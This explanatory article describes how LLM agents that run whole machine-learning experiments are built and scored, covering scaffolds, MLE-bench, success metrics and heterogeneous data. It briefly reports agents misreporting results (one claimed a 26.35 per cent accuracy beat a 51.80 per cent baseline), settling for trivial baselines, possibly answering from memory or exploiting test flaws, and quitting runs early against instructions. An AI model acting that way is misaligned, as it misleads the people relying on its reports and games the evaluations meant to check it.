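# How LLM agents that run whole machine-learning experiments are evaluated, and why they succeed less often on heterogeneous data

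## What does an agent do when it runs a whole machine-learning experiment?

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. A machine-learning experiment consists of preparing the data, choosing a kind of model, training it and checking how well it does. Data scientists have mostly done this work by hand, with much trial and error. Researchers are now giving the whole job to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

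An LLM alone produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The LLM writes a command or some code, the program executes it and returns the output, and the LLM writes the next command, until it finishes or runs out of time. The LLM in an agent is called the backbone model. The program around it is called the scaffold (or "harness"), and it sets the agent's steps, tools, memory and search method. A run is one complete attempt at one task, from raw data to final output. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 24 hours for a run on each of the 75 tasks in *MLE-bench*, which come from past competitions on the data-science website Kaggle.

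### One run from start to finish

Suppose a plant laboratory wants a model that labels new photographs of leaves as "healthy" or "diseased". It has 5,000 labeled photographs, and 500 more whose labels it withholds.

The agent starts with a folder of materials. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, built from medical-imaging competitions. It gives the agent a task description, labelled training data, unlabelled test data, a sample of the required output, and a script for scoring its own attempts. Other benchmarks supply less, but a description and a dataset are the minimum.

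The description states the goal and usually the metric, the formula that turns a set of predictions into a score. For the leaves it might be accuracy, the share of photographs that get the right label. Accuracy does not suit every dataset. *Agentomics-ML* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents on DNA and RNA data, reports that in some genomic tasks the cases of interest make up less than one per cent of the data. A model that always answers "no" is then more than 99 per cent accurate but useless, because it finds none of those cases.

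Next the agent inspects the files. It lists the folders, opens a few photographs, counts the labels and checks whether the images are all the same size. This step can go wrong. In 2024, Chan and colleagues saw one scaffold, MLAB, repeatedly try to read files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the most text an LLM can take in at once.

Then the agent splits the data. It might set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 labelled photographs as a validation set and train only on the other 4,000, the training set. This helps it detect overfitting, in which a flexible model memorises its training examples, including accidents such as a thumb in the corner of many diseased pictures, and then does badly on photographs without the thumb. The model's score on the training set is a poor guide to whether this has happened, so the agent compares candidate models on the validation set. The laboratory's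 500 photographs form the test set, whose labels stay hidden and are used only to compute the final score.

The agent needs a test set as well as a validation set because validation scores become less reliable as the agent reuses the same data. If it tries a hundred models on the same 1,000 photographs and keeps the best, that model's score will be partly due to luck. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes part of the gap between validation and test scores to using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final model. A random split can also make the validation score too high. If the laboratory photographed each plant ten times, photographs of the same plant will end up in both the training and validation sets.

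The model takes numbers as input, so the agent has to choose how to represent the data as numbers. For leaves, it could shrink every photograph to the same size and store the colour of each pixel. It then picks a kind of model, perhaps a neural network already trained on millions of everyday pictures, and writes a script that loads the data, trains the model and prints the validation score.

The script may well crash, for example because a library is missing or the arrays have the wrong shape. The agent sends the error message to the backbone model, which rewrites the faulty lines, and the agent runs the script again. Once the script works, the agent has a first candidate, with a validation accuracy of, say, 86 per cent. It spends most of a long run changing something, such as the learning rate or how the script crops the photographs, training again and keeping the better version.

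At the end, the agent delivers either a file of predictions or an inference script, a program that loads the finished model and labels whatever data a user gives it. MLE-bench requires the file, with one line per test case, and Chan and colleagues let agents check its format as often as they like without learning its score. Martinek and colleagues require the script, which is harder to deliver because it has to work later, without the agent, on files the agent never had. The section "What counts as success?" covers how benchmarks differ in scoring these outputs.

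### AutoML, one-shot code and agents

Attempts to automate this work are older than LLMs. The field of automated machine learning, or AutoML, had a well-known success in 2015, when Feurer, Klein and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, presented auto-sklearn. It searches a fixed menu: 15 classification algorithms, 14 methods for transforming the features and 4 for cleaning the data, with 110 adjustable settings (hyperparameters) between them. The search problem has an exact form. Cut the training data into $K$ parts, and let each part serve once as the validation data while the model trains on the rest. Then find the algorithm $A^{(j)}$ and settings $\lambda$ that give the lowest average loss $L$:

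$$A^\star, \lambda^\star \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)},\,\lambda} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\left(A^{(j)}_\lambda,\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Trying every combination of settings would take far too long, so Auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model that predicts the loss from the settings, tries the settings that look most promising, updates the statistical model and repeats. To save time, it begins with settings that did well on the 25 most similar datasets in a collection of 140. At the end, it combines many of the models it has trained.

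The restriction comes from the problem definition, which requires each example to be a feature vector, a row of $d$ numbers with the same $d$ for every example. Somebody has to turn the leaves into such rows first, and the search cannot find the best way to do it if that way is not among its options.

In one-shot code generation, a user gives an LLM the task description, the LLM returns a complete program, and the user runs it. The program isn't limited to a menu of options and can contain anything the LLM can write, including a loader for an odd file type or a new neural network. But the LLM can't correct the program after an error, so one wrong column name ends the attempt. Martinek and colleagues tested this approach without human help by sending the same prompt to each LLM five times, then extracting and running the code automatically. A one-shot baseline is worth comparing with any agent's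 results because it gives a first idea of how much the loop adds to what the backbone model can already do.

Agents are free to write any code, and they also get feedback on it. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the change from AutoML as a move from searching over predefined configurations to searching over code. But an agent writes new code for each dataset and can introduce a new mistake each time, whereas auto-sklearn chooses among tested components from a standard library.

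### How scaffolds choose the next step

After each result, the agent has to decide whether to start over, repair a broken script or refine one that works. Scaffolds differ mostly in how they make this decision.

AIDE, the scaffold of Jiang and colleagues, treats the run as an optimisation problem. It searches a space $\mathcal{S}$ of possible programs for $s^\star = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$, where $h(s)$ is the validation score of program $s$. The scaffold stores every program it has tried as a node in a tree, linked to the version it came from. A hard-coded rule determines the next step. If the tree does not yet have enough independent first drafts, the backbone model writes another. If a program is broken and has not reached its limit on repair attempts, the model debugs it. Otherwise, the model improves the best working program, making only one change at a time so that any difference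 in the score has a known cause. The model receives a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, and a preview of the data that includes details such as the number of rows and the column names.

Always improving the current best is a greedy policy, and Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, object that greedy search tends to get stuck: a mediocre approach that scores well early takes all the effort. One remedy is Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play Go. In the version of Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, the scaffold walks down the tree from the root and at each fork takes the branch $v$ with the highest value of

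$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}}$$

Here $Q_v$ is the total reward that the branch has earned, $N_v$ is the number of visits to it, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches with a high average reward, and the second favours branches with few visits. Suppose one branch has 10 visits and a total reward of 12, and another has 2 visits and a total reward of 1. With $C = 1$ they score about 1.70 and 1.61, so the search chooses the first branch. With $C = 2$ they score about 2.20 and 2.73, so it chooses the second. In ML-Master, a broken script earns a reward of −1. A working script earns one point for beating the best score so far, another for fixing a fault in its parent, and another for completing a round of improvement. The scaffold also abandons scripts that it keeps failing to repair or that have stopped improving.

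In a tree search, a good idea in one branch doesn't reach the others. Du and colleagues therefore add links between branches, turning the tree into a graph. When a branch has gone several steps without progress, the scaffold gives the backbone model the best programs from other branches to borrow from. When the whole search stalls, the scaffold starts a new branch that merges ideas from several others. The search also narrows over time. It mostly follows the UCT formula at first, then increasingly goes straight to one of the best programs found in any branch.

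*Data Interpreter* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has the LLM break the job into tasks and draw a graph of which tasks depend on which. For a problem about predicting the state of a machine, the tasks might be data exploration, correlation analysis, outlier detection, feature engineering, training, evaluation and visualisation. The agent writes and runs code for one task at a time and rewrites the code after an error, up to a set number of tries. If a task still fails, the LLM revises the plan from that point and keeps the finished tasks before it. The graph orders the tasks within one experiment but does not by itself compare alternative models, as AIDE's tree does.

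Martinek and colleagues use a scaffold that fixes the experiment's steps in advance, so the LLM does not set even the plan. The agent explores the data, chooses a representation and a model, writes the training and inference scripts, and trains the model. It chooses which commands to run within each step, but it cannot move on until its output passes an automatic check. For example, the scaffold runs the inference script on dummy data to check that it accepts the right inputs and produces predictions in the right format. After all the steps are complete, the LLM reads the training and validation scores and writes advice for the next round, such as a warning about overfitting.

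General coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have no search rule for machine learning. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) describes them as systems that inspect and edit files, run commands, observe failures and make repairs. The backbone model decides what to do next, including when to stop. Leaving it to decide when to stop was a handicap in 2024, when Chan and colleagues found that two general-purpose scaffolds often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting for improvements until the time was up. Backbone models have since become much stronger, and some designers now let them do more of the planning. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) replaced the rule-based tree search of ML-Master with a loop. The agent writes a research plan, tries several directions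 in parallel, and uses what it has learned to write the next plan.

Elaborate search may not work much better than simple search. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six scaffolds on 18 research tasks, using the same backbone model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. The best was a four-stage tree search, with a mean improvement of 0.193 on a scale set by each metric's full range. A simple greedy search, which keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, reached 0.192, and a Monte Carlo tree search came last. Greedy search did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and broader search did best where they rarely did. Every task in FML-bench starts from a codebase that already works, so the result is about improving a program and is little evidence of how well agents get a first one to run on awkward data.

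How an agent stores its past attempts also affects its score, though perhaps less as models improve. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling a history too long for the context window, with the rest of the agent held fixed. One drops the oldest attempts, and the other keeps a short digest of every attempt and lets the agent reopen any of them in full. On ten Kaggle competitions, the digests raised the mean score by 7.9 per cent with gpt-oss-120b but by only 1.6 per cent with gpt-6-sol. gpt-6-sol had less room to improve because it already scored 93.2 on a scale where 100 is the gold-medal threshold.

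For these reasons, it is risky to credit a result to the backbone model alone. *Scientist World* (2026) compares models from seven providers and treats each model together with its scaffold as the unit of comparison. It makes sense to read most results in this field the same way.

### What makes a dataset heterogeneous

The leaf dataset was an easy case because it had one kind of data, in a common file type, from one source. A heterogeneous dataset mixes kinds of data, formats, sample lengths or sources, so no single standard recipe for loading and modelling fits it. "Heterogeneous" covers at least five separate properties. A dataset can have one without the others, and they cause problems at different points in a run.

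1. Mixed modalities. A modality is a kind of data, such as images, text, tables or DNA sequences. A biological study may combine DNA sequences with measurements of gene activity and of small molecules in the cell. In a milder case from Kenia and colleagues, each stroke patient has three types of MRI image, and the model has to use them together to outline the damaged tissue. The agent must decide how to bring the parts into one model.

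2. Unusual file formats. Researchers in medical imaging often store three-dimensional scans as NIfTI files, and biologists often store gene measurements from single cells as h5ad files. The usual tools for photographs and spreadsheets do not open either. Some tasks also require the predictions in such a format, so the agent can stumble at both ends of the run.

3. Samples of varying length, or in pairs. Photographs of different sizes can be shrunk to match, but cutting a DNA sequence to a standard length may remove the part that matters. One dataset that Martinek and colleagues use has two RNA sequences in every sample, one of them of varying length. Neither sequence predicts the answer alone. The label depends on how the two interact, so a model that reads only one of them has nothing to learn from.

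4. Data from several laboratories or instruments. Huang, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *HarmonyCell*, work with single-cell datasets that share the h5ad format and still do not fit together. One laboratory writes "CRISPRi-KRAS" where another writes "KRAS knockdown", and a column is "CellType" in one file and "cell_line" in the next. Matching the names solves only half the problem, because tissues and donors differ as well. A run can finish without an error here and deliver a model that works for the laboratories in the training data and fails on the next one.

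5. Very large single samples. A digital pathology slide can have more than a billion pixels, enough for some 20,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models. The script has to cut the slide up, make a prediction for each piece and put the results back together. One that tries to load the whole slide at once can run out of memory before training begins, and then there is no model to score.

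## What counts as success?

A run that produces no model has failed, but a run that produces one may yield a model that is useless, adequate or as good as anything an expert has built. Papers differ on which of these outcomes count as success, so a "success rate" of 80 per cent can mean quite different things in two papers.

### From working code to expert performance

Suppose the plant laboratory had turned its leaf task into a public competition, and 400 teams had entered. An agent's run on the same task could then reach any of these levels:

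| Level | What it means for the leaf photographs |
|---|---|
| The code runs | The training script finishes without an error |
| The output has the required form | The file has 500 lines, each with a permitted label |
| A trained model and a reusable inference script exist | The laboratory can label next month's photographs without the agent |
| The score beats a baseline | The model is more accurate than, say, always answering "healthy" |
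| The score beats the median human entry | The model outranks more than half of the 400 teams |
| The score reaches a medal | The model would have finished in the top 100 |
| The score matches the best expert method | The model is as accurate as the best that any specialist has built |

The levels are roughly in order of difficulty, but a run can miss one and still reach the next. For example, an agent that submits only a file of predictions might earn a medal without giving the laboratory a model it can use on new photographs.

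Whether the code runs is a question about one script, and a run may involve a hundred or more. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, tested AIDE, the tree-search scaffold, with a small open backbone model on 17 of the 22 easier Kaggle competitions that make up MLE-bench Lite. In eight-hour runs, only 13.4 per cent of the scripts finished cleanly, but 78.4 per cent of the runs ended with a valid set of predictions. The second figure is the completion rate, the share of runs that deliver a valid result in the required form. Many papers call it the success rate. If $v_i$ is 1 when run $i$ delivers a valid result and 0 when it doesn't, then over $n$ runs

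$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The success rate depends on which tasks are included. Ko and colleagues left out five competitions on which their agents rarely made progress, so their rate would probably have been lower across all 22.

Agents can struggle to produce a correctly formatted submission. In *MLE-World*, three runs on a task to clean up noisy document scans ended without a valid one. The agent repeatedly mishandled image shapes and wrote files with missing identifiers or the wrong number of rows.

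A submission file can also be valid when the agent has done hardly any machine learning. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw agents settle for a simple baseline built on the median when the task called for a model of the images. MLE-bench has rules against a worse shortcut, in which the agent fills in the answers from its own knowledge. Chan and colleagues require a separate model to produce the predictions, and they use GPT-4o to search the agent's logs for violations. They also disqualify code that is more than 60 per cent similar to any of the competition's 50 top public notebooks.

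MLE-bench requires only a file of predictions, while Martinek and colleagues require an inference script. A run that produces a good model but no inference script could therefore pass MLE-bench and fail in their study.

### Beating a baseline

An early benchmark in this field, MLAgentBench, put the line at a baseline. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, gave agents 15 tasks, many of them with starter code that trained a simple model. A run succeeded if its final result improved on the average performance of that model by more than 10 per cent. For a metric where higher is better, and reading the 10 per cent as a relative gain, a final score $s$ has to satisfy

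$$s > 1.1\,b$$

where $b$ is the baseline score. By this measure, success rates in 2023 ranged from almost 90 per cent on a well-known dataset of scientific papers to zero on a newer language-modelling challenge.

How much a success means depends on the baseline, $b$. In four of the tasks the starter code did not run by itself, so Huang and colleagues compared the agent with random guessing. One of these tasks was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Guessing is right half the time, so a model with 56 per cent accuracy would have counted as a success. *Agent K*, a study of an agent for Kaggle competitions, criticises the benchmark for this. A strong baseline can make success impossible. Once the baseline is about 91 per cent accurate, no model can improve on it by more than 10 per cent, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

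The threshold also gives no idea of how far there is left to go. A fairer scale would put the baseline at 0 and the best expert result, $h$, at 1:

$$g = \frac{s - b}{h - b}$$

If the baseline for the leaves were 70 per cent accurate and the best expert model 90 per cent, an agent would need just over 77 per cent to succeed under the MLAgentBench rule, which is about a third of the way from the baseline to the expert. But the scale needs a trustworthy value of $h$, which may not exist for a new dataset.

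At every level, someone other than the agent has to do the scoring, because agents can misreport their results. In one of the 2023 runs, an agent claimed that its test accuracy of 26.35 per cent improved on the baseline, even though the baseline figure listed directly above it was 51.80 per cent.

### Medals and percentiles

Chan and colleagues moved the line up in 2024 by comparing agents with the people who had entered the original competitions. Kaggle ranks each team's final entry on a "private" leaderboard, which uses test data that the teams could not check their scores against during the competition. MLE-bench places the agent's score on that leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

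| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The extra 0.2 per cent adds one gold for every 500 teams, rounded down, so a competition with 1,221 teams has 12 gold places. Kaggle varies the cutoffs so that a medal should stand for a similar achievement in any competition. The gap between beating the median and winning a medal therefore depends heavily on the number of teams. Beating the median always means finishing in the top half, but a medal requires an agent to finish in the top 40 per cent of 200 teams or the top 10 per cent of 2,000.

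The main measure in MLE-bench is the medal rate, the share of runs that earn at least a bronze. Chan and colleagues also report how often agents meet lower standards. The best agent they tested in 2024 made a valid submission in 82.8 per cent of runs, beat the median in 29.4 per cent and won a medal in 16.9 per cent.

The ranking of agents can also change from one level to the next. Nie and colleagues tested ten models with the same scaffold on MLE-bench Lite. Qwen3-Coder 480B, an open-weight model, made a valid submission in every competition, while GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort did so in 90.9 per cent. But GPT-5.1 won medals in 22.7 per cent of the competitions and Qwen3-Coder in only 9.1 per cent. On a set of harder and mostly newer competitions, GPT-5.1's valid rate was only slightly lower, at 85.7 per cent, but its medal rate fell to 4.8 per cent.

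Some papers allow several attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs reaches the chosen level. If an agent makes $n$ runs at a competition and $c$ of them win a medal, the estimate for that competition is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over competitions. With two medals in eight runs, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.79. In a slide presentation of MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues defend the measure on the ground that, in the real world, people can run many attempts and keep the best. That is true if they can tell which attempt is best. The laboratory would have to choose by validation score, and the winner on the validation set may not be the run that would have earned the medal. For a user, pass@k is therefore an upper limit.

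A percentile gives credit for every place gained on the leaderboard, whether or not it crosses a medal line. MLE-Dojo, a training and test environment with more than 200 Kaggle challenges, has a measure of this kind called HumanRank. Kenia and colleagues use another for the medical-imaging competitions in ReX-MLE. For a submission at rank $r$ among $N$ entries, the formulas are

$$\text{HumanRank} = 1 - \frac{r}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{ReX-MLE percentile} = 1 - \frac{r-1}{N}$$

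First place among 20 entries scores 0.95 on HumanRank and 1.00 in ReX-MLE. The gap is always $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of entries, so it hardly matters on a leaderboard with a thousand teams. A percentile also depends on who entered, so scores are hard to compare across benchmarks with different human entrants.

### What to do with failed runs

A mean score can cover all runs or only the completed ones. Huang and colleagues reported the average improvement over the baseline only for runs that made a valid submission. Suppose agents A and B try the same 100 tasks. A completes 96 and B completes 78, but B is clearly ahead on completed tasks, with a mean score of 0.70 to A's 0.60.

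The penalised score counts every failure as zero. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, then over $n$ tasks

$$\text{penalised score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i s_i = \text{completion rate} \times \text{mean score of completed tasks}$$

A scores $0.96 \times 0.60 = 0.576$ and B scores $0.78 \times 0.70 = 0.546$, so A is now ahead. B would have to complete a little over 82 per cent of the tasks to match A.

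Which agent is better depends on the user. A company that wants to process hundreds of datasets without supervision would probably choose A. A scientist with one dataset, who can restart the agent after a failure, might do better with B. But B's average of 0.70 may overstate its performance. If B fails mostly on the hard tasks, its average covers an easier set of tasks than A's, and the two averages are not comparable.

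MLE-World is a small language model that predicts what a script will print, including errors and scores, without running it. Ko and colleagues attached it to AIDE and tried five ways of using its predictions to choose among candidate scripts. One, Fusion, has the backbone model combine the candidates into a new script. Another, UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score, then picks the candidate with the best total. The researchers measured success by leaderboard percentile, here the share of human entries that a submission beats.

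| | Completion rate | Mean percentile, completed runs | Mean percentile, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 88.2% | 51.1 | 45.1 |
| Fusion | 96.1% | 49.1 | 47.2 |

UCB has the higher mean on completed runs, but Fusion has the higher mean on all runs. Ko and colleagues also compared the 44 pairs of runs in which both methods produced valid output on the same task, and the means were almost identical, at 52.09 for UCB and 52.22 for Fusion. Nearly all of Fusion's overall lead came from cases where only one of the two methods produced valid output. This can't be seen from either column of means, which is a good reason to compare agents on the tasks both have completed, alongside the penalised score.

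Counting a failure as zero also requires a scale on which zero is the worst result. This is true of percentiles but not of many metrics. On AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, guessing scores about 0.5, so an agent that delivers a worthless model scores about 0.5 higher than one that delivers nothing. On metrics that measure error, zero is a perfect score, so the results must be converted before a failure can count as zero.

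### How a measure can reverse a ranking

Ko and colleagues also compared gold medals with percentiles. They ran each method 51 times, three times on each of the 17 tasks, with eight hours for each run. "Base AIDE" is the scaffold without MLE-World. In Pairwise, an LLM judge compares the candidate scripts two at a time.

| | Valid runs (of 51) | Gold medals | Any medal | Mean percentile, failures as zero |
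|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base AIDE | 40 | 6 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Pairwise | 47 | 8 | 14 | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 49 | 3 | 11 | 47.2 |

Base AIDE has twice Fusion's gold rate, 11.8 per cent against 5.9 per cent. The two are level on medals of any colour, but Fusion is well ahead on valid submissions and mean percentile. Pairwise wins the most golds of the three but, like Base AIDE, trails Fusion on mean percentile.

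The explanation lies in the runs that did not win gold, which all count equally as failures in the gold rate. Fusion had 46 valid runs without gold, and on average they beat about 46 per cent of the human entries. Base AIDE had 34, which beat about 38 per cent on average, and another 11 runs that delivered nothing.

The gold rate also depends on very few tasks. On 12 of the 17 tasks, no method won gold, and on nine of those, no method won any medal. More than half of the golds came from one competition, on detecting insults in online comments. It had only 50 teams, so the top five places earned gold, and 17 of the 18 runs by the six methods did so. That task raises every method's gold rate but barely separates the methods. On the other tasks, a single lucky run can matter, since each of a method's 51 runs is worth about two percentage points of its gold rate.

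A competition on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs is an extreme case. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC, also called AUROC), and 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect 1.0, the score required for gold. A submission with 0.99996 puts only about four in every 100,000 pairs of pictures in the wrong order, but it ranks behind all 150 teams and wins no medal, because bronze goes only to the top 10 per cent, or 122 places. By percentile it does as well as a perfect submission, since both beat the same 87.7 per cent of teams.

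For these reasons, Ko and colleagues draw their conclusions from the mean percentile and give medal rates only for comparison with MLE-bench. They cite *AIRA_2*, which also ranks agents by percentile and argues that medal thresholds amplify noise and hide progress on hard tasks. Nie and colleagues switch to percentiles because their easy set consists mostly of practice competitions whose leaderboards are so crowded at the top that medals mean little.

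All-or-nothing scores are also a problem for training agents. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its runs receive. If only excellent final results were rewarded, most runs would receive nothing and the model would learn little. The researchers therefore run several baseline methods of increasing complexity on each training task and turn the scores into milestones for the reward. They evaluate the trained models by medal rate on MLE-bench Lite and by HumanRank on MLE-Dojo.

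Percentiles also have a weakness, because a small gain in accuracy can produce a large gain in rank when human scores are close together. In a competition on converting written English into its spoken form, 96.4 per cent accuracy is at the 6th percentile and 99.0 per cent is at the 47th. Ko and colleagues reply that averaging over 17 tasks limits the effect of any one leaderboard. That helps with the mean, but it doesn't show whether the extra accuracy would matter to anyone using the model.

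Fusion's lead is also less certain than the table suggests. In later 12-hour runs, its mean percentile was 47.5 and Base AIDE's was 45.4, a difference of 2.1 points with a standard error of 3.1. The case for percentiles does not depend on Fusion being the better method, but even a smoother measure needs enough runs to compare methods reliably.

### Grading the process as well as the result

All the measures so far assess only what the agent delivers. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that examining how the agent worked was more useful for improving it than a single score. For one image-classification task, they sorted the runs by what went wrong: the agent invented results, got stuck on a bug, filled its context window or made a bad plan. People did the sorting because LLM graders were too unreliable at the time.

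*BiomniBench*, a biomedical benchmark from May 2026, bases its main score on the agent's process. The paper argues against grading only outcomes because a correct answer can come from memory, from exploiting a flaw in the test, or from bad reasoning that happens to give the right number. A sound analysis can also get no credit because it differs from the reference solution. The first release has 100 data-analysis tasks, each drawn from a published paper and developed with one of its authors or another expert. Graders score the agent's whole record of work against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that task.

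Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that compares gene activity in two groups of samples. It returns a clean plot, a ranked list of genes and a confident interpretation, but it has scaled the measurements incorrectly and ignored batch effects, the differences that arise when laboratories process samples at separate times or places. No error message appears, and the mistake may affect months of laboratory work. Phylo's rubrics for the benchmark assess how the agent handled the data, which methods it chose, whether it applied the statistics correctly, how reliable its sources were, and whether its reasoning was coherent. For a survival study, one criterion is that the data end up with one row per patient.

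In *BiomniBench*, agents reliably based their claims on real sources but fell short on choosing methods, interpreting the biology and scientific reasoning. Changing the scaffold affected scores more than moving from one generation of models to the next. A score based only on the final outcome could have shown the scaffold's effect, but not that the agents were weak at choosing methods.

Some faults in outcome grading can be fixed without a rubric, by correcting the questions and reference answers. Phylo examined BixBench, an older benchmark of short questions about biological data, and found that some questions were ambiguous and some reference answers were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 39.5 per cent on the full benchmark and 65.3 per cent on 50 questions that Phylo's staff and outside experts had checked and, where necessary, corrected. The checked questions still had right and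 wrong answers, so much of the improvement probably came from better questions.

The two parts of the *BiomniBench* argument are also not equally important when the task is to train a predictive model. A hidden test set does not penalise an unusual method, because a leaf model that labels the photographs correctly gets full marks whatever approach the agent took. Right answers for the wrong reasons are a more serious concern. If the diseased pictures have a thumb in the corner, a model that recognises the thumb will score well on any test photographs with the same thumb. Someone might notice this by reading the code and looking at the data, but not from the test score alone.

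The evidence that process grades are reliable is mixed. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, a fixed rule marks each run's final answer as right or wrong, and several LLM judges score the work against a rubric. Runs with a correct answer averaged 75.9 per cent on the rubric, and runs with a wrong answer averaged 58.7 per cent. Rubric scores therefore track the outcome to some extent, while giving credit for useful steps in runs that fail at the end. But failed runs still averaged more than half the marks, so a good process score is weak evidence that the agent has delivered something usable. Phylo also has a stake in these evaluations because it makes an agent, Biomni Lab. In Phylo's preliminary test on 15 tasks, Biomni Lab scored 65.0, ahead of the other agents and just behind a group of senior pharmaceutical scientists at 68.5.

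## How well do agents do on Kaggle competitions?

Most of the evidence about agents that run whole machine-learning experiments comes from Kaggle competitions, especially those in MLE-bench. The best published medal rate on its 75 competitions rose from about 17 per cent in October 2024 to 80 per cent by August 2026. Most of these competitions have clean data in familiar formats, so they show what agents can do when the data are easy to work with.

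### How OpenAI built MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the 5,673 finished competitions in Kaggle's public records. They dropped those run by community members, which get less checking, and reviewed the other 586 by hand. At least two machine-learning engineers screened each competition in the final set. Each competition needed a clear description, a metric that a script could compute without Kaggle's servers, and answers that fit in a plain-text table (CSV). Its training and test data also had to come from the same distribution. This last condition mostly excludes one of the hardest problems with heterogeneous data, which is getting a model to work on measurements from a laboratory that isn't in its training data.

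Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth. They checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. MLE-bench then ranks an agent's score on the new test set against human scores on the old one. This comparison is reasonable with 20,000 photographs but shaky with a very small dataset. One competition, on finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, has only three training samples, one of which is the new test set.

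By default, an agent makes three runs at each competition, and each run gets 24 hours, 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. Running all 75 competitions once takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. OpenAI, which maintains the code and a public leaderboard, allows teams to depart from these defaults but asks them to report it, and several teams have used 12 hours. In 2024, changing the number of GPUs made little difference. GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold won medals in 9.1 per cent of runs with no GPU, 8.7 per cent with one and 10.2 per cent with two. Chan and colleagues read some of the logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

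They also sorted the competitions by complexity, based on how long they estimated an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Twenty-two competitions are low complexity (under two hours), 38 are medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are high (more than ten hours).

### What the Lite version contains

The full benchmark is expensive to run, so OpenAI suggests that teams with less money use only the 22 low-complexity competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite.

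| Kind of data | Competitions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and other images | 10 | Dog breeds, leaf species, cactuses seen from the air |
| Short texts | 6 | Insulting comments, sentences from horror stories |
| Tables | 4 | Taxi fares, properties of materials |
| Sound recordings | 2 | Whale calls, birdsong |

Lite takes up 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set. One skin cancer competition accounts for 116 GB of Lite's total, and 17 of the 22 datasets are smaller than 1 GB. Four of the image competitions are medical (see "What happens with medical images?").

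Standard methods work well on data like these. For photographs, for example, an agent can adapt a pretrained image network to the new labels. Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026), in *Why Solve It Twice?*, found that advice from one Lite competition often helps with another. Their agent writes short notes after each competition on what worked. On a first pass without notes, it won medals in 9 of the 22 competitions. The researchers then reran the 13 failures with general notes and notes on the same type of data, and the agent won medals in 8 of them, bringing its total to 17 of 22 (77.3 per cent). In the competition on insults, for instance, the agent noted the best language model to start from, and it reused this advice in the competitions on toxic comments and horror stories.

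Some of those eight would probably have succeeded on a second try anyway. But Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled test on eight competitions with a fixed collection of 159 notes. The agent won medals in all eight when it loaded only the relevant notes, and in five when it loaded either no notes or the whole collection at once.

### From 17 per cent to 80 per cent

These entries from OpenAI's leaderboard show how quickly medal rates rose:

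| Date | Scaffold | Backbone model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| Sept 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.1% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 36.4% |
| Nov 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 65.2% | 45.6% | 31.1% | 48.4% |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
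| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
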